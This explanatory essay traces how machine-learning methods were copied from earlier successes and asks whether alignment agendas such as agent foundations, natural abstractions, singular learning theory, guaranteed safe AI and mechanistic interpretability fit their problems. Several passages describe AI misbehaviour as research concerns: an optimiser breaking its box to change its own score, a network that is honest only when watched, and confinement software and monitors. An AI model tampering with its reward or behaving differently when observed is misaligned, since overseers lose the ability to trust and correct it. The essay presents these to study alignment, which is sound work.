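The ImageNet contest depended partly on telling dog breeds apart, yet it was a good guide to progress on other tasks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that the ranking of programs is surprisingly stable from one set of images to another, even though a program's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other. When researchers built a deliberately different dataset called ImageNot, full of noisy material from the web, and retrained the main ImageNet designs on it from scratch, the designs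 finished in the same order. The ranking on ImageNet also largely agrees with the ranking on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in just ten classes, so researchers could try an idea there with little computation before running a full-sized test.

### From images to text

A network trained to name the objects in ImageNet's pictures learns to detect edges in its lower layers, then patterns, then parts of objects, all of which help with other visual tasks. Researchers therefore took networks already trained on ImageNet and adjusted them to new tasks, such as finding people in a picture and working out their poses. The initial training is called *pretraining* and the adjustment is called *fine-tuning*. By 2018 this was routine for images, but people working on text still trained most of each network from scratch.

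Language researchers had tried to copy the method and failed. A network that had learned from one body of text tended to forget it while learning a new task, and one attempt in 2015 needed millions of documents from the new task to perform well. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, argued that the idea was sound but researchers didn't know how to train such networks. They first trained a network to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles. They then adapted it to each task cautiously, unfreezing one layer at a time from the top down and making each layer learn 2.6 times more slowly than the one above it.

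In January 2018, "Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification" reported that training a network to predict words in general text, then fine-tuning it for a specific task, cut errors by 18–24% on most of six standard datasets. With 100 labelled examples, the network judged whether film reviews were favourable as well as one trained from scratch on 1,000. When it could also train on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled examples.

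That July, in The Gradient's *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, Sebastian Ruder asked what an "ImageNet for language" would need. He was looking for the essential ingredient, though he didn't use the term. He concluded that the data had to include millions of examples and represent the whole field. Several language tasks had enough data, but some were easy to cheat at. In a popular test of whether one sentence follows from another, for instance, a program could get about 67% right without reading the first sentence.

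Ruder chose next-word prediction. Continuing "The service was poor, but the food was" requires knowing which words describe food and that "but" signals a contrast. Any text can serve as training data, without labels. Ruder correctly expected pretrained language models to become standard within about a year. He was less accurate about their limits, since he doubted that a single model could learn enough from text alone.

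### From text to images

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for translation. It compares every word in a passage with every other word and learns how much weight to give each comparison, an operation called *attention*.

Comparing every pixel in a picture with every other pixel would take far too much computation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, which would require about 2.5 billion comparisons. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treated each square as a word. That leaves 196 squares and 38,416 comparisons. They changed as little else as possible so that they could use the existing software for text almost as it was.

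At first, when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the copy scored a few percentage points below older networks of similar size. Those networks have assumptions about pictures built in, for example that nearby pixels belong together and that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. The transformer had to learn nearly all of this from data. With 303 million training images it did, and in October 2020 the best version reached 88.55% on ImageNet. The previous best was 88.5%, so accuracy barely improved, but pretraining took about a fifth as much computation. A researcher who had stopped after the small test would have missed that the transformer needed more data.

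### Copies that failed or came too early

For decades, artificial intelligence researchers treated chess the way geneticists treat the fruit fly, as a simple case for studying a general mechanism. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions, which disappointed researchers who had hoped to learn how people think. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, complained that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing.

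The fruit fly is useful to geneticists because it inherits its genes by the same mechanism as other animals. Chess and everyday reasoning don't share a mechanism in this way. A chess program has all the rules, the position of every piece and an exact test for whether it has won, but a program that advises a patient or runs an errand has none of these advantages.

Expert systems failed for a different reason. These programs drew conclusions from "if–then" rules supplied by human specialists. In the 1970s they did well at narrow jobs such as interpreting the output of a mass spectrometer, and companies then tried to copy that success in areas like medical diagnosis. But people had to write down every rule, and these broader jobs needed far more rules. Koch and Peterson mention a medical system that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the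 fact that men can't have such diseases. By 1984 leading researchers were warning that the technology was 15 years old and its intelligence limited. There was no contest that would have shown investors these limits, and the market collapsed a few years later.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward, is the most instructive case because copying past wins first failed and then worked. In 2015 DeepMind reported a network that had learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen and the score. *The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework* (2025) credits shared collections of games and simulated robots with speeding up such work. In 2016 a DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Many researchers thought that harder and more varied games would lead to general agents.

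OpenAI tried this directly. In December 2016 it released Universe, a collection of more than a thousand games, websites and other programs in which an agent looked at the screen and used a virtual keyboard and mouse. Little came of it, and OpenAI had abandoned it by 2018. Its game-playing agents kept improving. In 2019 a team of them beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of about 45,000 years, but they couldn't do anything other than play that game.

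The method lacked a starting program good enough to earn some rewards. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, with ten possible actions at each step and only one of them right. A program that acts at random will finish once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it will practically never earn a reward to learn from. A program that already chooses correctly 80% of the time will finish about once in 87 attempts. In many Atari games even random play earns a few points, so the method could start from nothing there, but it couldn't do so on a website.

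Pretrained language models gave reinforcement learning a head start. By 2022 OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to make such models follow instructions, with a reward based on people's preferences. Rewards are cheaper and more reliable when a computer can check them, such as whether the answer to a sum is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a pretrained model it had trained further with such rewards and without any worked solutions from people. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

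By 2026, agents trained along these lines were often completing software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. AI has advanced especially quickly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the results. The people behind Universe were therefore right about the goal and the method, but several years early. The advances they needed came from research on predicting text, which had little to do with games.

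### Should resembling the brain have counted?

In 2008, four years before AlexNet, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the main popular argument for neural networks, which was that since the brain is a massively parallel network of simple units, an artificial network of simple units should be intelligent too. Yudkowsky's *Failure By Analogy* compares this to an alchemist who coats lead with lemon glaze because gold is also yellow, and to inventors who gave their flying machines flapping wings. He wrote that the networks of the day shared little with biological neurons except "the spiderwebby look". The Wright brothers looked at birds, but they calculated that their aeroplane would fly from the behaviour of air, and that calculation would have held even if birds had never existed.

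This is logically correct, because two things can share any number of features and still differ in the one that matters. Mary Hesse's comparison of the earth and the moon illustrates the same point. Later history also gives the argument some support. Convolutional networks, the type that won in 2012, borrowed an idea from studies of the visual system in cats, but the usual training method has no close counterpart in biology, and transformers resemble the brain less than the networks they replaced.

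The essay was a poor guide to what would work, though. Readers still argue about whether Yudkowsky was predicting that neural networks would fail or only denying that the brain was a reason to expect success. Either way, all his comparisons were with failures, and a reader who followed them would have bet against the method that now underlies every leading AI system. He also made fun of somebody who estimates the brain's computing power and buys a supercomputer to match, asking why computing power should have much to do with intelligence. More computing power was not enough by itself, but it made most of the difference between LeCun's network and AlexNet.

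The essay overlooks that when an idea is easy to test, an analogy only has to be good enough to justify the test. Benjamin Franklin's comparison of lightning with electricity, for example, only had to justify an experiment. Several of Yudkowsky's readers made a similar objection, saying that analogies are a good way to come up with guesses.

He came close to making this point himself when he accepted that analogy often works in mathematics, because mathematicians get quick feedback and can see the entire insides of the things they compare. Machine learning researchers get quick feedback too, but they can't see inside their systems in the same way. The feedback was enough for them to build systems that perform well, though they still have a poor understanding of why those systems do. Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, describes the field's progress, partly as a criticism, as driven by performance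 and "alchemical" experimentation. Unlike the alchemists, however, these researchers could see from a score when an experiment had failed.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offers a rule for choosing what to copy. He argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use more computation overtakes theirs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommends search and learning because both keep improving as computers get cheaper.

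Both essays warn against copying the mind. Yudkowsky objects that a resemblance proves nothing, while Sutton argues that what people know about their own thinking is too simple and that building it in gets in the way later. Sutton's rule is more useful, because researchers can use it to decide which templates to prefer. It did well on its first major test. In 2019 Sutton wrote that modern vision networks had kept only convolution and a few similar assumptions, and the next year Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed most of those too.

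Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within a week. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), he objects that machine learning still needed human ingenuity, since people had to design the convolutional networks and collect and label the data. He also thought that the energy and hardware required should count against a method that depends on ever more computation. The objection about ingenuity is fair. Howard and Ruder's careful training schedule also relied on human knowledge, although it was knowledge about how networks learn, not about grammar. Even language models fit the rule imperfectly, since they first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Sutton himself raised this doubt in 2025.

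A more basic limit is that a program can use more computation to learn only if it has some measure of whether it is improving. Sutton's examples all have a winner or a right answer, so they can't show how well the rule would work on problems that have neither.

### Problems with a given form

In *Artificial intelligence for science*, Battleday and Gershman (2024) call a scientific problem "easy" if its form is given, however much work the solution takes, and "hard" if somebody still has to work out what the question is. Predicting a protein's shape is easy in this sense. The input is a sequence of amino acids, the output is a three-dimensional structure, and the score is how far each part is from where it should be.

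Their example is the discovery of oxygen. A program from the 1980s appears to rediscover it by finding and repairing a contradiction between two statements about mercury. But the programmers had chosen those two statements from a mass of confused observations, and had let the program treat a gas as an ingredient of a solid. In the eighteenth century, most chemists in continental Europe did not think air could combine chemically with anything. Antoine Lavoisier had to change that view and start weighing the air before he had any equation to balance.

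Copying past wins worked in machine learning in large part because researchers mostly worked on problems that others had already defined. ImageNet's creators decided that naming objects in photographs was the right thing to measure, and Ruder had to argue for predicting words over four or five other tasks. But once one group had defined a problem, thousands of researchers could try borrowed methods on it.

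Those trials were easy to run because data was plentiful, a computer could work out the score, each trial took days instead of years, and a failure did little harm. A bad ImageNet entry wasted some of the researchers' time, whereas a bad medical expert system could harm a patient. These conditions make it easier to test whether a method will carry over to another problem, but they don't guarantee that it will, since chess met nearly all of them.

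Easy scoring can also lead researchers to neglect alternatives to the leading method. Koch and Peterson analysed 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 and found that after 2013 work on neural networks grew rapidly, while work on rival methods stayed flat even though the field was growing fast. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the safest choice for a researcher in that situation is "incrementally advancing proven methods". Nobody knows what the neglected methods would have achieved. Neural networks were out of fashion in the early 2000s, and they were available in 2012 only because a few people had kept working on them.

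The conditions are also weakening. The Max Planck Institute's article explains that language models train on so much of the internet that nobody can be sure their training data doesn't include material like the test. When researchers combine many tests into one ranking, adding a weak model can change which of the strongest models comes first. Once models are as good as the people who mark their work, researchers can have other models do the marking, but those judges favour their own answers. Even the best statistical correction for this bias helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked examples would. Alignment researchers face the same difficulty from the start.

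## Do alignment agendas modelled on physics and mathematics fit their problem?

A contest needs someone who can judge the entries. Where nobody can, researchers might instead understand a system well enough to predict its behaviour before they switch it on, as astronomers predict eclipses. Four alignment agendas aim to do this, and each is modelled on a success in physics or mathematics.

### Agent foundations, chess and rockets

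In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, took up *agent foundations*, the search for mathematics that would describe any capable reasoner, whatever it is made of. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists topics such as how a reasoner should model the world, make decisions, and handle uncertainty about mathematics.

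One template was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no calculating machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from the ones before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by following every legal line of play to the end of the game, then working backwards to find the best move. *Unbounded analysis* explains that this search is finite because a game is a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. No computer could complete the search, but Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, did part of it and estimated the rest.

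*MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay, argued that people who couldn't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power were missing an idea and should look for it first. It gave the examples of Shannon and his contemporaries, who had found such ideas for chess, and of Alan Turing and Andrey Kolmogorov, who had done the same for computation and probability.

MIRI's own example is a computer the size of Jupiter with instructions to make as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to get the highest score from an indestructible box, brute force would be enough. The computer could treat every program up to some length as a guess about the box, discard those that contradicted what it had seen, and take the actions that the rest predicted would score highest, without examining how any of them represented the world. If the box were breakable, the best plan would probably be to open it and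 change the score. No such box measures diamond, so the computer has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and find them again after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. In 2015 nobody knew how to write a program that could do this, even with unlimited computing power.

MIRI used spaceflight as its other template in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue set in a world that has aeroplanes but no Newtonian physics. Beth, a mathematician, wants to know how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless earth for ever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anybody who could plot a course to the moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She wants to raise the chance of success above roughly zero, and doesn't expect a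 "mathematical assurance of any physical proposition".

The cannonball is a very good idealisation. To orbit just above the ground, it would need a speed of √(gR), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the earth's radius. This comes to 7.9 kilometres a second, close to the International Space Station's speed of about 7.7. Space is almost empty, as the idealisation assumes, and Newton could check his theory against generations of measured planetary positions. Even so, *An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy* points out that reaching the moon raised many other problems, several of them at least as hard as the theory.

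Agent foundations has neither of these advantages. Nobody knows how closely an ideal reasoner resembles the systems that companies train, and there is nothing like the motion of the planets to check the theory against. Chess also had complete rules and an exact definition of winning before Shannon began, which the diamond example lacks. MIRI could fairly answer that this is why the work is needed. But the chess analogy then explains why the missing idea would be valuable and gives little reason to expect that somebody will find it.

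The other precedents have a similar weakness, because they also formalised something people could already do. When Kolmogorov published his axioms for probability in 1933, gamblers and insurers had been calculating odds successfully for more than two centuries. Turing is a stronger precedent, because his theory came before electronic computers, but he could still model his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Alignment theorists have no working example of a safe superintelligence to formalise. MIRI's list also contains only successes, so it can't show how often such efforts fail.

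### Logical induction

The best-known result of agent foundations concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who has already drawn every logical conclusion. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact then follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would more sensibly assign a 10% probability to its being a 7.

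*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means a price of 30 cents. The paper's *logical induction criterion* requires, roughly, that no trading strategy a computer can run efficiently makes unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

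Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents as n grows. A trader can sell one share for every digit and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. The price has to approach 10 cents to stop this. Or suppose the reasoner charges 60 cents each for the claims that a certain program outputs 0 and that it outputs 1. They can't both be true, so a trader who sells both takes in $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The reasoner must therefore learn to price such pairs at no more than $1 in total, often long before it can run the programs.

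Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets the criterion. It takes more and more possible traders into account, and each day it sets prices at which they can together gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. They proved that its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and that it learns to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities while avoiding the usual paradoxes.

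This result successfully copies an earlier argument. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that anybody who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the argument but allowed only efficient traders to bet, since a reasoner with limited time can't guard against a trader with unlimited time. The argument requires a way to profit from bad beliefs, and the new problem had one too.

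They also called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, doesn't make decisions, and has poor guarantees about how soon its good properties appear. The proofs show whether the criterion works, but not whether it helps anyone make an AI system do what people intend.

### MIRI's change of direction

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a new, engineering-heavy kind of alignment research. Nate Soares, then its director, wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed". MIRI began to cut back its research, and in 2023 it turned to policy and public communication. MIRI (2024) explained that alignment research, its own and others', had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

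MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024, although the failure that Soares described was not a failure of agent foundations. In the discussion of MIRI (2024), the newsletter that announced this, a staff member said that the leadership didn't have enough hope in the work to keep supporting it, though the staff member thought it did more good than harm. An employee answering questions about the fundraiser in MIRI (2025) still called the team "a slam dunk at the time", because it had produced many ideas that people now use to discuss agency. No experiment had produced evidence against agent foundations, and it is hard to think of one that could have.

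Critics in the same discussion complained that MIRI's arguments date from before deep learning and have hardly changed. The employee replied that MIRI's case never depended on how people would build AI, and that neural networks make matters worse because nobody designs their inner workings. That is a reason to worry about neural networks, but it doesn't show that the mathematics of ideal reasoners describes them.

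Several former members of the team, including Scott Garrabrant, restarted the work in 2026 at a new nonprofit called Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says they are studying concepts, trust between agents and the foundations of game theory. He expects this work, like most AI safety research, to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon, and thinks delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority.

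### Natural abstractions and the temperature of a gas

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, studies how to find a human concept inside another mind's model of the world, a question the diamond example raises. He models his approach on thermodynamics. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone across the room needs only a few summary quantities, such as its temperature and pressure, to know how it will affect them.

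Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that, for most systems in the world, only a small amount of information about the system matters far away from it, that human concepts such as "tree" pick out that information, and that a wide range of other minds would learn the same concepts. If this is right, an AI will probably represent many of our concepts internally, and researchers might be able to find them and use them to define its goals.

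There is some evidence that people and neural networks converge on similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concept before they hear the word. Neural networks contain structure that people can interpret, and researchers can sometimes merge parts of different networks into one that works. But most language models learn from much the same human writing, which would make them resemble us and one another even if the hypothesis were false.

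The mathematics starts with two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a hidden quantity Λ that somebody uses to explain why they are related. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Their standard example is a gas in equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions. Both regions have the same temperature, so it can be determined from either one. Once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one region give no further information about those in the other.

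Now suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different hidden quantities. Bob's quantity mediates between the two parts, so it must contain all the information they share. Alice's natural latent can be read from either part, so it is part of that shared information. Bob's quantity therefore determines Alice's. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the AI's model must contain her concept in some form.

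Wentworth and Lorell also proved that no weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his explanation, since it accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share. That explanation determines Alice's concept only if she can read the concept from X₁. The same argument applies to X₂, and the two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold only approximately, which matters because exact cases are rare. In another of their examples, somebody tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with a second batch. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the two batches will almost certainly have the same majority. If it lands heads 51% of the time, about one batch in four will have more tails, so one batch is a poor guide to the other.

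Thermodynamics works so well because it deals with enormous numbers of molecules. The temperature of a simple gas can be estimated from the energy of N of its molecules with a typical error of about √(2/(3N)). For ten molecules that is 26%, and for 10²⁰ molecules it is less than one part in ten billion. A concept such as "tree" may have similar redundancy, since a leaf, a branch and a shadow are each evidence of the same tree. It is much less clear that "what this person would want on reflection" does. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist, and the concepts that matter most for alignment may lack one.

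The theorem also guarantees only that Alice's concept is a function of what Bob knows, not that the function is simple enough to find. And an AI can understand a concept without pursuing it, as a swindler understands honesty. Still, researchers can measure how nearly the two conditions hold in real data and in trained networks, which gives this agenda a source of feedback that agent foundations mostly lacks. Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that physicists are unusually good at finding ways to make progress on the hard problems, and he has at least turned a metaphor from physics into testable statements.

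### Singular learning theory and the free energy of a network

*Singular learning theory* concerns the kind of system that companies do build. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it to explain learning machines with many redundant parameters, and took its central quantity, *free energy*, from statistical physics. Physicists use free energy to work out which state a material will settle into. Water molecules have lower energy as ice but more possible arrangements as liquid, and the temperature determines which matters more.

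In Watanabe's theory, the rival states are regions of possible settings for a network's parameters. After n training examples, the free energy of a region is approximately

F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss (a measure of error) at the best setting in the region, and λ is the *learning coefficient*. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The term nL corresponds to energy, and λ log n measures how few settings do nearly as well as the best one.

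An older formula uses half the number of parameters instead of λ. It assumes that the loss rises in every direction from the best setting, like the sides of a bowl, but in neural networks it often doesn't. Two models, each with a single parameter w, show the difference. Suppose the right answer is always 0.

1. Model A predicts w, so its squared error is w². Model B predicts w², so its squared error is w⁴.
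2. After n examples, a setting remains plausible as long as n times its error is below about 1.
3. For model A, that means w is within about 1/n^½ of zero. For model B, it is within about 1/n^¼. After a million examples, these distances are 0.001 and 0.03.
4. The free energy includes minus the logarithm of this width, which is ½ log n for model A and ¼ log n for model B.

So although both models have one parameter, λ is 1/2 for model A, matching the older formula, but only 1/4 for model B. Networks have many directions like model B's because a signal passes through several layers of weights that multiply one another.

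The formula also suggests why learning might happen in stages. Take a simple solution with a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, and a more complicated one with a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 15:

| Training examples | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complicated solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 579 | 604 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 5,192 | 5,138 | Complicated |

The preference switches at about 4,200 examples, much as water freezes at a particular temperature. If both solutions used the same number of parameters, the older formula would penalise them equally and favour the complicated one from the start.

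Researchers have looked for such stages in real training. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen, Daniel Murfet and colleagues studied a toy network that has to compress several numbers into two. It tended to pause at one solution and then move abruptly to another, with the loss falling and the estimated λ rising. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues tracked λ in a language model with about three million parameters. They used changes in λ to divide training into stages, then examined what the model could do in each. The model first learned which words commonly follow one another, then longer common phrases, and then how to find an earlier occurrence of a phrase in the same text and copy what came next.

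In 2025 Garrett Baker, Murfet and colleagues borrowed another tool from physics. Physicists study a material by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring its response. Baker and colleagues shifted the training data slightly, for example towards computer code, and calculated how each part of a small language model would respond. Parts with similar functions responded similarly.

The main doubt is whether training reaches the equilibrium that the theory describes. The free energy formula applies to an ideal Bayesian learner, which gives every setting its probability given the evidence. Companies train networks with gradient descent, which starts from one setting and moves downhill in small steps. It may never reach the region that the theory predicts, so a stage in training isn't necessarily the switch that the formula predicts. On the other hand, the researchers checked their methods early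 and on small cases. For networks without the usual nonlinear steps, mathematicians know the exact value of λ, and the estimates agree well with it. Experiments can also contradict the theory within days.

λ can't show whether a network has learned the right thing. A network that is honest and one that is honest only when somebody is watching could have the same loss on the training data, and the dishonest one could have the lower λ. Murfet's group, Timaeus, joined with the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute in June 2026 to found Resolution, which accepts a version of this limit. Singular learning theory might supply the "knobs", by showing when to intervene in training, but not the settings. The two groups joined partly because the institute's team works on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, which might provide the settings.

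### Guaranteed safe AI and the verified program

Some programs come with a proof that they work. In 2009 a team in Australia published one for seL4, the core of an operating system. The code was about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof that it meets its specification ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. Such proofs prevent real mistakes. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported more than 300 bugs in ordinary compilers, the programs that translate code for a computer to run. They also tested CompCert, a compiler with a proof, and found errors only in parts that the proof did not cover.

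David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed extending this method to AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their framework, a *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The AI can be an opaque neural network, as long as the verifier can prove that its actions, or the programs it writes, are safe.

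A self-driving car is a simple example. In the world model, a car moving at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, stops in a distance of v²/2a. The specification is that the car must never touch an obstacle. The verifier proves that the car always starts to brake while it still has enough room to stop. At 20 metres a second with good brakes (a = 8 m/s²), it needs 25 metres. On ice, where a might be 1 m/s², it needs 200, so a car that starts to brake at 25 metres will hit the obstacle even though the proof contains no mistake. On a dry road, the car might stop safely but cause the lorry behind to crash, because the specification doesn't mention the lorry.

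Proving was a bottleneck for seL4, but it no longer looks like a bottleneck in general, now that Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis in millions of lines of computer-checked code. People can trust such a proof without reading it because the statement it proves is short and mathematicians agree on what it means. Nobody knows how to write "This system will not cause serious harm" in Lean, even though that statement is also short.

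Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. The overall chance of disaster could then be as high as slightly more than 1%. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change that figure, so reducing it substantially would require a better world model.

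Supporters of the framework have good replies. A world model can allow for a range of conditions, such as every road surface from dry tarmac to ice, though a car relying on it would have to drive more cautiously. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler system when the two differ. Some specifications are also fairly easy to write, including many for the software meant to confine an AI system and keep its weights secret. AI that is good at proofs could make such software much safer within a few years. That would be valuable, but it is a smaller aim than a guarantee about everything a superintelligence might do in the world.

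Resolution's founders take a similar view of research in general. They expect AI to take over much of the work of proving theorems, but they write that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions", and they don't think current models have the judgement of the best human researchers.

### When trial and error is too dangerous

The best argument for theory is that tests can miss whatever the testers haven't thought of. *MIRI's Approach* describes an experiment that Bird and Layzell ran in 2002, in which a program searched for a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. One of its designs worked without the built-in capacitors a human engineer would have used. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up a signal from a nearby computer. A test on a simulated board would have missed this unless somebody had thought to simulate radio waves. If a superintelligent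 system found a plan this unexpected, people might not get another attempt.

Theory can also miss things that matter in real systems when its assumptions leave them out. An account of an ideal reasoner, a learner at equilibrium or a perfectly modelled environment may describe a system that nobody builds. Newton's cannonball avoided this problem because observations showed how little the ideal case differed from the real one. Singular learning theory is closest to having such a check, since its predictions concern networks that people can train now, but its predictions about alignment are less developed than those about learning.

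Resolution intends to use theory and experiment as two separate filters. Its founders hold that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but they expect their theories to be toy models, so experiments could add something even to a formal proof. They hope to prove that certain training methods would make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given enough training and some assumptions about how the system learns. They would then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can, but they don't aim to prove that a neural network is safe.

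They will have the money to try this on a scale new to alignment theory. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is certain, and the rest depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing it needs. Its founders say they will also look for obstacles that show why alignment is hard. Such results could be useful sooner than a guarantee. The barrier theorems for matrix multiplication showed that one family of methods would never get far enough, years before anybody had a better one. A similar theorem about a popular alignment method would give companies a reason to stop relying on it, even if nobody knew what to use instead.

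## Can neural networks be understood the way biology understood cells?

Alignment theorists try to work out from general principles how a neural network will behave. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* instead start with a trained network and ask what parts it has and how they interact. They openly borrowed this approach from biology, which also studies things that nobody designed.

### The microscope and three claims

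*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed a "cellular biology of deep learning". The microscope had given biologists a new object to study, the cell, and Olah and colleagues hoped that looking closely at single neurons would do the same for researchers studying neural networks. They copied the format of Theodor Schwann's 1839 statement of cell theory, which claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that each cell is both a separate entity and a building block, and that cells form much as crystals do. The first two claims survive in modern biology, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues also made three claims, and accepted that some might be wrong too.

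Olah and colleagues' first claim is that the basic unit of a network is the *feature*. Each neuron produces a number, its *activation*, and a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, either a single neuron or a fixed mixture of several. They thought most features stand for something a person can understand, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Their best evidence came from neurons that seemed to detect curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. When they rotated an image of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. They also built a curve detector by setting its connections by hand, and it behaved much like the original. The claim would be wrong if most directions had no consistent description, or if descriptions that fitted one set of images failed on another.

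The second claim is that features connect to form *circuits*, which researchers can read like small algorithms. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its connection strengths, so repeated failures of such predictions would refute the claim.

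The third claim, *universality*, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It would fail if networks trained on similar tasks learned unrelated features. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in several image networks but called their evidence anecdotal. They didn't think the claim's failure would be fatal, but it would leave them like biologists in a world where every species had completely different cells, with little reason to study cells in general.

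### More features than neurons

One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that it wasn't responding to anything these had in common. Neurons like this make circuits hard to read, because a connection between two neurons that each respond to five unrelated things could represent any of 25 relationships.

One proposed explanation, called *superposition*, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent cats, cars and boats using three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for boats. Multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in a feature's direction and adding the results gives the value of that feature, with negative totals counted as zero.

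| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Boat reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works when one feature is present, works less well with two and fails completely with three, so it is useful only if the features rarely occur together. Neither neuron has a clear meaning by itself, although the features do.

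A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then has to rebuild the original activations from the list. Researchers train it to keep the following total low:

error in rebuilding + c × number of nonzero entries,

where c sets how heavily they penalise each entry. If the network really does pack rarely used features together, each entry should end up standing for one of them.

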